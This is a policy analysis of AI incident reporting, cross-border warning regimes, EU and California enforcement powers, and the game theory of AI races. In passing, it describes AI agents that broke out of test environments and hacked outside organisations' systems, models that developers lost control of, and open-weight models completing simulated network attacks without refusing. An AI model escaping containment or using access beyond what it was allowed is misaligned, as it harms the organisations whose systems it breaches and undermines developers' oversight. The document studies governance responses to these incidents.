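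The last recommendation depends on the third, because no one can judge a repair without knowing why the failure happened. METR and Redwood could not examine any of OpenAI's repairs in their inquiry. A follow-up check could be fairly simple. Testers would put the same kind of agent back in the repaired environment, give it a task it cannot complete by permitted means, and see whether it gets out.

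### Legal protection for early reporters

The argument for protecting companies that report incidents is that they fear a report will be used against them. The Medicare breach supports this argument only in part. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts, and did not mention fear of a lawsuit. If that is the whole explanation, the most useful protection would be a narrow one that spares companies a penalty for honest mistakes in their first notice. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

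Australia is considering broader protections for AI developers. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review's suggestion that these be "analogous to existing Limited Use protections", which restrict what Australian cyber agencies can do with information that a hacked organisation volunteers. In general, the agencies can use the information to deal with the attack but cannot pass it on to build a regulatory case against the organisation.

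The analogy is imperfect because the existing rules protect the victims of hacking. OpenAI's agent did the hacking, so there is a stronger public interest in holding the company to account. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable because fines are too small to matter to them. The government's review also suggests exploring a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct. A company that could be prosecuted may be reluctant to volunteer details, even if the reporting rules offer protections.

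American aviation has a workable compromise. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The deadline encourages prompt reporting, and OpenAI's 29 days would have missed it. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and the pilot must have a clean record for the previous five years.

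### How other fields warn across borders

Companies' reports help one government at a time. Three older systems show what a duty between governments could look like.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | How fast | If a state stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | The state responsible for the facility tells the states that the release may physically affect, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | "Forthwith" | Another party can seek arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice, unless the silent state has opted out |
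| International Health Regulations (2005) | The state where the event occurs tells the World Health Organization (WHO) | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | WHO can use other sources, demand an answer within 24 hours and share what it knows with other states |
| Annex 13 to the aviation treaty, adopted by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | The state where the accident occurs tells the states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and ICAO for larger aircraft | With a minimum of delay, even if information is incomplete | Another of these states can ask to take over the investigation, and can begin its own if it gets no reply in 30 days |

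Governments agreed on the nuclear convention five months after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The convention covers accidents at private facilities under a state's jurisdiction, as well as releases that may cross a border but have not yet done so. It also requires contact points available at all times. All three features would suit AI. Under an equivalent rule, the United States would have had to warn Australia about the Medicare breach. But it could have done so only after OpenAI told an American authority, so a duty between states would also require domestic rules that make companies report incidents to their own governments.

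The convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident. This weakness became obvious in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced the likely source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no state has admitted responsibility. Neighbouring countries at least knew that something had happened. An AI agent that copies files leaves no such cloud for other countries to detect, so a state that stayed silent would be much harder to catch.

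The health regulations have a better way of deciding what is worth a warning. Apart from a short list of diseases that always count, a state asks four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A state must notify WHO if it answers yes to two of the questions. If the test is applied loosely to the Medicare breach, the answer on impact is no, since Albanese himself called the direct implications minor. But the breach was unusual because it was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's agents had also caused incidents at organisations around the world, which suggests a risk of spread. With two yes answers, Australia would have warned its partners even though the harm was small. The same test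 would filter out most routine failures.

WHO can also act without waiting for the affected state. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a public notice from Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases, and the next day WHO asked China to confirm it. China replied on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the regulations allow. An international AI body with the same right could have asked the American government about the Hugging Face breach as soon as Hugging Face published its notice.

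The health system also shows how other governments can discourage reporting. South Africa alerted the world to the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries banned travellers from the region. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by briefly keeping first notices confidential among governments, though that would delay warnings to private companies that also need them.

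Annex 13 is the most useful model for investigations. Its stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and it requires the investigating authority to be independent. It covers near misses, which aviation calls "serious incidents", a term the EU AI Act uses differently. The states that designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. When investigators recommend a safety measure to another state, that state must say within 90 days what it will do, or why it will do nothing. GovAI wants similar follow-up for AI.

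Under an Annex 13 arrangement, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare case because the incident happened there, and an American representative would have taken part. Air-crash investigators usually find the wreckage and flight recorders in the country where the aircraft came down, but OpenAI's equivalent records were on its own computers in another country. An AI agreement would therefore have to oblige the developer's home state to obtain the records and hand them over.

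Even a strong investigation rule can fail if the investigating state is at fault. Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, and Iran then led the inquiry. Canadian investigators complained that the final report did not explain why the shootdown had happened. This is a reason to guarantee the victim's country a role in any AI investigation led by the developer's home state, particularly if that state's military or intelligence services use the developer's models.

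### The channels that exist now

No treaty specifically requires one government to warn another about an AI incident. The closest legal duty is in the EU, where national authorities must immediately notify the European Commission of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Neither that duty nor developers' reporting to the AI Office obliges the EU to alert non-member countries.

Existing cybersecurity channels can carry some AI warnings. National cyber-emergency teams already exchange technical alerts, and in 2024 the UN opened a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for serious computer incidents. These contacts would have been useful for the Medicare breach, which involved an ordinary weakness in a server. They are less suited to incidents in which a model deceives its developer without attacking any computer, or gives dangerous biological advice. The directory also doesn't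 specify which AI events justify a call.

Public databases cannot fill the gap because they depend so heavily on news reports. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor classifies those reports automatically. The monitor also records many events that no government needs to hear about. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), describes a four-hour fault that inconvenienced users. The monitor carries a notice that its entries do not represent the official views of the OECD or its members, which limits their use as warnings between governments.

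The signers of the Paris Call of November 2026 promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadline. Australia says it is working with others on common standards for reporting. For now, if Australia's AI Safety Institute found that a widely used model could escape from a standard test environment, officials would have to decide for themselves which countries to tell, whom to contact there and how much to say.

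## Enforcing the rules

A government that learns of an incident in time still needs the power to make the developer change something. Few governments have that power over a frontier developer, and by early December 2026 none had announced a fine under a law written for frontier AI.

### Six steps from a rule to a penalty

Enforcement starts with jurisdiction, which means the law has to cover the company, the model and what the company was doing with it. The regulator then asks for information. If the answers are not enough, it inspects, which for AI can mean testing the model or reading internal records. If the regulator then finds that the company broke a rule, the company can dispute the finding. The regulator can impose a penalty only after that, and the company can appeal to a court.

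Enforcement often fails before anyone sets a fine, though the size of the fine gets most of the attention. If a law does not cover unreleased models, a case like the Medicare breach fails at the first step. If a regulator can ask questions but not inspect, its finding depends on what the company chose to tell it.

| Jurisdiction | What the authorities can do | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
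|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Demand information, test models, order changes, keep a model off the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information only |
| California, SB 53 | The attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts in 2027 |
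| US federal government | Use general laws, such as those on exports and deceptive business practices | Depends on the law | No frontier AI statute; a voluntary accord |
| China | Require registration before launch, order corrections, suspend a service | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the worst cybersecurity failures | In force |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Investigate and order corrections | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
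| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Investigate and give guidance | None | In force |
| United Kingdom | Test models if the company agrees; apply existing laws on data and online safety | None specific to frontier AI | No frontier AI statute |

Illinois's SB 315 follows California's approach and also starts in 2027. China's maximum fine is small compared with the EU's, but Chinese authorities can stop a public service from launching, which could cost a company far more than the fine.

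Frontier developers have faced penalties under older laws. South Korea's privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (under $3,000) in 2023 for reporting a data leak too late. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €15 million in December 2024 over ChatGPT's use of personal data, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. The strongest American action of 2026 also relied on a general law. Bertuzzi (2026) mentions in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that US export controls led to the withdrawal of an Anthropic model based on Mythos because of concerns about its cyber capabilities. Anthropic had not broken a safety rule, so the case gives other developers little idea of what they must do.

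### What the EU can demand

The EU is the only jurisdiction in the table with specific powers over frontier models at all six steps. Its duties for model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) explains that providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

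A request for information already carries some legal risk for the company. The European Commission's *Article 101* page, which reproduces the act's rules on fines, lists incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would not have to prove that the model was unsafe.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can get access to a company's AI model to test it. The Commission can request access to the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the full access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do, so that the company cannot learn the test questions. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a company that refused the Commission could face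 a fine.

When the Commission appoints outside experts to run the test, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may shrink an already small pool of experts. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI, so the Commission may find it hardest to appoint the people who know OpenAI's systems best.

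The Commission needs to open formal proceedings only to impose a fine. Before opening them, it can demand information, test a model and order urgent interim measures. These can include keeping a model off the EU market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider broke the act.

Once proceedings are open, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and can see the documents behind the findings, with some limits to protect business secrets. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing the proceedings, but the Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

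### Where the OpenAI and Anthropic cases stand

In August 2026 the Commission took its first regulatory step under these rules. Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) reports that it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies information requests, according to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

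Officials were asking questions about possible breaches, but the Commission had not opened the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine. Some news outlets called this an investigation, which was right in an everyday sense. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the EU "is investigating" both companies, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said in its headline that the Commission had opened an investigation.

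As of 6 December, there were no preliminary findings against OpenAI or Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings as early as December, possibly delayed until January.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

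The cases may fail at the first step, jurisdiction, because both companies' incidents happened during tests. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written at Apollo Research before these incidents, analyzes the competing interpretations of the Act.

The main obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing done before a model or system is on the market or in service. On a plain reading, the exemption covers a hacking test in an environment that was supposed to be closed.

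Pistillo bases his case for a wider reading partly on the act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for the provider's "own use in the Union". He therefore argues that the exemption can end when a company begins using a system itself, even if it never sells it. According to one of the act's recitals (explanatory passages that help courts interpret the articles), a model also counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is in service. On this reading, the act would cover an unreleased agent that a developer's engineers in Paris use to write code. The argument is harder to make if all the engineers are in San Francisco, though Pistillo suggests that using the agent's output in the EU might be enough for the act to apply.

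The same recital also supports the opposing view, because it excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided these processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines include some internal use among their examples of placing a model on the market. Cases in between are difficult, such as an agent that only helps design the company's next model. That agent might be essential to a future product but not to any current one.

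A second exemption, in Article 2(6), covers AI that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research. A developer might argue that automating AI research is science. To draw the line, Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law, which separates small-scale scientific work under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. By analogy, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but agents that improve the developer's training methods would not. He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is clearly science despite its scale, and EU data protection law counts even privately funded technological development as scientific research.

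A one-off hacking test does not look like internal use under any of these readings. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models. Pistillo points out that for a model the act covers, this duty applies throughout its life, including development before release. Because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face breach, is now public, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI managed the model's risks properly during development, without claiming that the act regulates every test. Bloomberg's sources seem to have meant something similar when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

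Even if a court accepted that argument, it would not cover the unreleased prototype in the same breach or the experimental model in the Medicare breach. The simplest solution would be for EU legislators to amend the act so that it expressly covers internal use and hazardous testing.

### Who does the work

The AI Office had 140 staff in the months before its powers began, and 40 of them worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August. Britain's institute, which cannot fine anyone, has more than twice as many technical staff. The EU plans to expand its testing capacity, especially in cybersecurity, but Virkkunen expects this to be operational only by 2027, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action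 plan on Cybersecurity*.

A Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts also advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. But most of the experts have other jobs, and they don't run the office's cases.

The office has so few people that it has to choose its cases, and people disagree about which ones it should take. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not neglect fundamental rights by devoting its resources only to hacking and loss of control. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hopes it will not waste its energy on "niche concerns" and wants it to follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. The break-ins are still a reasonable place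 to start, because they have already affected outsiders and the companies admit that they happened.

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it has with the EU's digital market rules. A long public dispute with Washington could also deter the Commission, even if its legal case is strong.

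The AI Office supervises the models and AI systems from the same company as their underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as recruitment software that one company builds on another's model. EU countries were supposed to name these authorities by August 2025, but many missed the deadline. Effective enforcement depends on countries naming them and giving them enough resources, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

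These authorities now have more time to prepare for their largest task, enforcing the rules for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed those rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Neither delay affects the duties of frontier model providers. If a hospital uses a system built on a frontier model, the Commission can therefore already supervise the model, but many of the rules for the system itself will not apply for another year or more.

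### California trusts first and checks later

California starts with less control over companies and tries to learn from what they disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, called this approach "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains how SB 53 applies it.

SB 53 is meant to solve what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The law therefore lets each large developer design its own methods for managing catastrophic risk, because the companies have much of the expertise. They must publish these methods, follow them and report critical safety incidents. The state then checks whether the companies' claims are true, and legislators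 can use the evidence to write better rules later.

The attorney general can thus enforce a company's own safety plan. If a developer promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons and then skips a test, the state can sue. A vague promise such as "we will conduct appropriate testing" is much harder to enforce, because the attorney general would have to argue about what "appropriate" means. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in these plans as one of the main choices California still has to make.

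California receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. But the law gives no state agency the right to test a model, so officials cannot easily check a company's test results for themselves. Singer and colleagues say California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and more complete information about serious incidents.

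The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025), the changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempting false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The legislature also made summaries of risks from internal use confidential. From 2027 the state will publish annual reports on critical safety incidents, but ZwillGen notes that these will be anonymised and combined, so readers will see how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

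The Carnegie report is a detailed guide to the law, but not an independent assessment of the law's design. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 report that proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works for the California office that receives the incident reports.

### How much a fine deters

A company tempted to break a rule can compare what it would gain with the fine it should expect to pay, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting it. For example, a company might have a turnover of €20 billion and a 5 percent chance that a regulator will catch and fine it.

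| | EU maximum | California maximum, one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | €600 million | $1 million |
| Expected cost at 5% | €30 million | $50,000 |
| Time the company takes to earn that much in turnover | About 13 hours | Under 90 seconds |

Suppose that skipping a safety test would let the company release its model earlier and gain €50 million. The EU's expected fine would exceed that gain if the chance of paying it were above 8.3 percent (50 ÷ 600). A regulator could raise the chance to that level by hiring more investigators or protecting more whistleblowers. In California, a single $1 million fine would be smaller than the gain even if the company were certain to pay it, so better detection alone would not remove the incentive to skip the test.

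The real figures could be quite different. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, so few companies would pay the full 3 percent. In California, a company that broke the rules 20 times could owe $20 million. The 5 percent probability is an assumption, and nobody can estimate the true one until regulators have completed some cases.

The calculation also leaves out losses other than fines, which may worry companies most. A public finding that a developer hid a danger could drive away customers and staff, or help injured people sue. An order that kept a model off the EU market could cost more than the expected fine. If the company in the example earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU and lost all of it for one month, it would lose about €330 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the EU's €15 million alternative is higher than the percentage, so it can matter more.

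These other consequences help explain why a law with a weak fine can still be useful. But they depend on somebody finding out what happened and making it public. Because California's reports are anonymised, they will add little pressure to comply.

### When the rule is only a promise

Most governments have not gone as far as California. The OECD has recorded more than 1,300 AI policies, and ENSURED (2025), a research project on global governance, notes that the vast majority are not binding. Governments are still adding voluntary texts. In September 2026, twenty governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, and China issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026).

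The main American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

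The accord is easier to check than most pledges because it sets dates. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. But the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an early contract might limit the auditor to questions that the standards later make irrelevant. The value of the audits will also depend on who pays the auditor, whether the auditor can publish a bad result, and whether the standards are specific enough for a company to fail them.

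Companies' record on earlier pledges is mixed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the promises they made to the Biden administration from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model parameters from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores do not prove that these companies broke their promises, because some may have had good security without disclosing it. But a government that relies on public statements could not tell which companies had kept their promises either.

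Another dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has broken a vague pledge. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its Seoul summit commitments, and Google said it was meeting them. No body had the authority to decide who was right, and Google would have faced no consequences for a violation.

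Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) similarly finds that companies across the industry report on their safety practices inconsistently, that outside scrutiny varies widely, and that companies usually choose speed over safety when the two conflict.

Pledges can still have some indirect legal force. If a company publicly claims to have an independent auditor but doesn't have one, it may be deceiving its customers, which American consumer law prohibits. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach uses a related argument. The risk of being sued gives companies a reason not to lie about their pledges, but they can also reduce that risk by promising less.

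The EU links promises to its law more directly. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Commission must consider commitments made under the Code when setting fines. Meta, the most prominent Western developer not to sign, has the same duties under the AI Act as its competitors but must find another way to show that it meets them.

### Enforcing rules while the evidence is thin

There is a serious case for enforcing the rules slowly. Bertuzzi points out that regulators have little experience with frontier models and that scientists do not agree on how to prevent large-scale harm. A heavy fine for failing to use a particular safeguard could push every company towards that safeguard, even if a better one appears six months later. Companies also complain that the AI Act makes them spend money on lawyers instead of engineers, and Europeans may get some of the most advanced models a few weeks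 late. If honest reports lead to large fines, companies may make less effort to find their own mistakes.

But weak enforcement can keep the evidence thin, because companies hold most of the information about their models and a regulator may have to demand it rather than wait for it. The risks are also less speculative than they were when California passed its law. Singer and colleagues note that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

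Regulators can be patient with a company that chose a reasonable safeguard and turned out to be wrong, since nobody yet knows which safeguards work best. They have much less reason to be patient with a company that hides an incident, gives false test results or refuses access to a model, because judging that conduct doesn't depend on unsettled science. The EU can already fine a provider for giving a misleading answer or refusing access. Using that power strictly would give regulators the evidence they need to judge safeguards. California would need a higher maximum penalty and a right to test models before it could do the same.

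## How far national rules reach

A higher penalty and a right to test models would strengthen California's law, but only against companies the state can take to court. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, argues that an international agreement on AI is now in every country's rational interest, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. There are four main reasons to think countries cannot close the gaps by acting separately: AI causes harm across borders, the evidence is often in another country, a country that restrains its developers may fall behind, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

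### Harm that crosses borders

In late 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would alter photographs of people to show them undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

Governments responded quickly but separately. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation, French authorities raided X's offices in Paris, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Just Security argues that none could act decisively for the others, so xAI did the minimum in each country.

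This approach leaves victims exposed. Even if a woman's country bans such images, a stranger abroad may be able to make one of her and post it. Her government can order X to hide the image at home, but copies can stay online elsewhere, and the person who made it may not have broken any local law. Just Security calls Grok an easy case because no country protects child sexual abuse material as free speech, and predicts that governments will do worse when they disagree about what is wrong.

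X's announcement on 14 January 2026 went somewhat further than that account suggests. As quoted by the German broadcaster DW, X said it had stopped all users from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, and it mentioned no countries. It blocked users from generating images of real people in such clothing only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Separate national threats therefore seem to have led X to announce a worldwide change to one feature. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images.

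I also doubt that a lack of international coordination was the main problem. X has filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok, and that X had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission can challenge such reports without help from any other government. Its investigation was still open in December 2026, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its own investigation in October. A treaty would not necessarily have sped up either regulator. The Medicare breach is a better example of harm that the victim's country could not have prevented, because Australia had no authority over OpenAI's internal tests.

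### Evidence in another country

The records that explained the Medicare breach were on OpenAI's computers. A foreign government has little power over such records unless the company has something to lose in that country.

The developer's home government can also restrict access to a model. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from its Mythos model. Britain's AI Security Institute still published results for Mythos 5 in December, so it evidently got access at some point. A country with no testing institute and weaker ties to Washington would find it much harder to get access.

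But governments can learn a lot about models developed outside their jurisdiction. In July 2026 the American testing body, CAISI (2026), and its British counterpart examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They published their findings a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

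Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only some tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on one benchmark. Still, they learned enough to warn the owners of weakly defended networks. They could not have learned from these tests what the model did during training or whether Moonshot was using a stronger one internally.

### Falling behind by restraining alone

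Fear of China shapes the policy of both American parties. The 2025 paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying "we want to win against China."

A game between two states shows when this fear makes racing the better choice. Each state decides whether to restrain its developers or race. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same choice.

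| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 or 4, depending on what racing alone is worth | 1 |

If the other state restrains with probability *p*, restraint has an expected value of 3*p*. If racing alone is worth 2, racing has an expected value of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 50 percent.

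Suppose a state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival will hold back. Its expected payoff is 1.4 from racing and 1.2 from holding back, so it races. If inspections raise its confidence to 70 percent, the expected payoff from holding back rises to 2.1, while the payoff from racing rises only to 1.7. Verification has then changed the state's decision without any penalty. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*, because both states want to hold back and each needs only enough confidence that the other will.

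If racing alone is worth 4 points, the expected value of racing is 1 + 3*p*, which is always one point more than that of restraint. A state would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and verification alone cannot solve it. An agreement would also have to make racing less attractive or restraint more so. For example, a 2-point penalty for racing alone would reduce its value to 2, and restraint would again be the better choice for a state more than 50 percent confident that its rival would show restraint too. The states would still need verification to detect violations and penalise them.

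Between these cases, the confidence a state needs for restraint to be the better choice rises steeply. It is 67 percent if the payoff from racing alone is 2.5 and 91 percent if the payoff is 2.9. If the payoff is 3 or more, restraint is never the better choice, however confident the state is.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma, and that winning is worth much less than it seems. The paper starts from the assumption that motivates a race, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals have a reason to attack a superintelligence project's data centres before it succeeds. Losing control of such a powerful system would endanger the country that built it, and even a system that stayed under control could let a few people overpower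 their own democracy.

In their example, a state's payoff is 10 if both sides show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone shows restraint. By the same calculation as above, restraint is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11 percent confident its rival will do the same. This is why they think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. But the numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on setting the payoff for racing alone well below that for mutual restraint.

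They also describe a case in which a rational state would race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their own project ends in loss of control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build superintelligence. Verification could reverse that decision by lowering the chance that China builds it to less than 10 percent.

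*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In the model, both race if they are nearly level and care more about losing the race than about catastrophe. If they take catastrophe more seriously, they can face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause if it trusted the other to pause too, or even a situation in which each would pause regardless of the other.

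The model also produces an outcome that the small game cannot show. A leader confident of its lead may pause for safety while the follower races to overtake it. Better verification would not help much, because the leader might know exactly what the follower was doing and still be unable to persuade it to stop.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium on superintelligence is limited but growing, as people become more worried about losing control. Their evidence that it is growing includes open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of how governments weigh the risks. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

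American officials have mostly talked as if racing alone would benefit the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a journalistic account of private conversations with the Biden administration, in which officials weighed every risk against the need "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", citing Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence.

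China's position is less clear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but might feel compelled to if Americans keep describing a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that the race is mainly between companies based in the United States. If so, American law could slow much of the race without an agreement with China.

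I think how far national rules can reach depends on how much restraint they require. A state that makes its developers test models for three weeks before release gives up little, so its rival gains little by skipping the tests. The EU and California have adopted rules without waiting for China. A state that stopped training more capable models for a year would give up much more, and American officials' statements suggest they would see a large gain in continuing while others stopped. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about arms control for superintelligence, but they think it is unlikely to succeed for AI in general because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

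### Models that nobody can recall

Companies can face the same problem as states. In October 2026, Moonshot limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it as an open-weight model. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from its reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

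On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. The released model was still far better than Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent, so a user who wanted a better hacking model than Moonshot's could choose DeepSeek's.

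Moonshot published the weights in November. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, measured the model's remaining ability to carry out cyberattacks. On a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, too few attempts to show which is better. Neither model completed the hardest range, and these ranges, like the institute's earlier ones, had no active defenders. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. Martin reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

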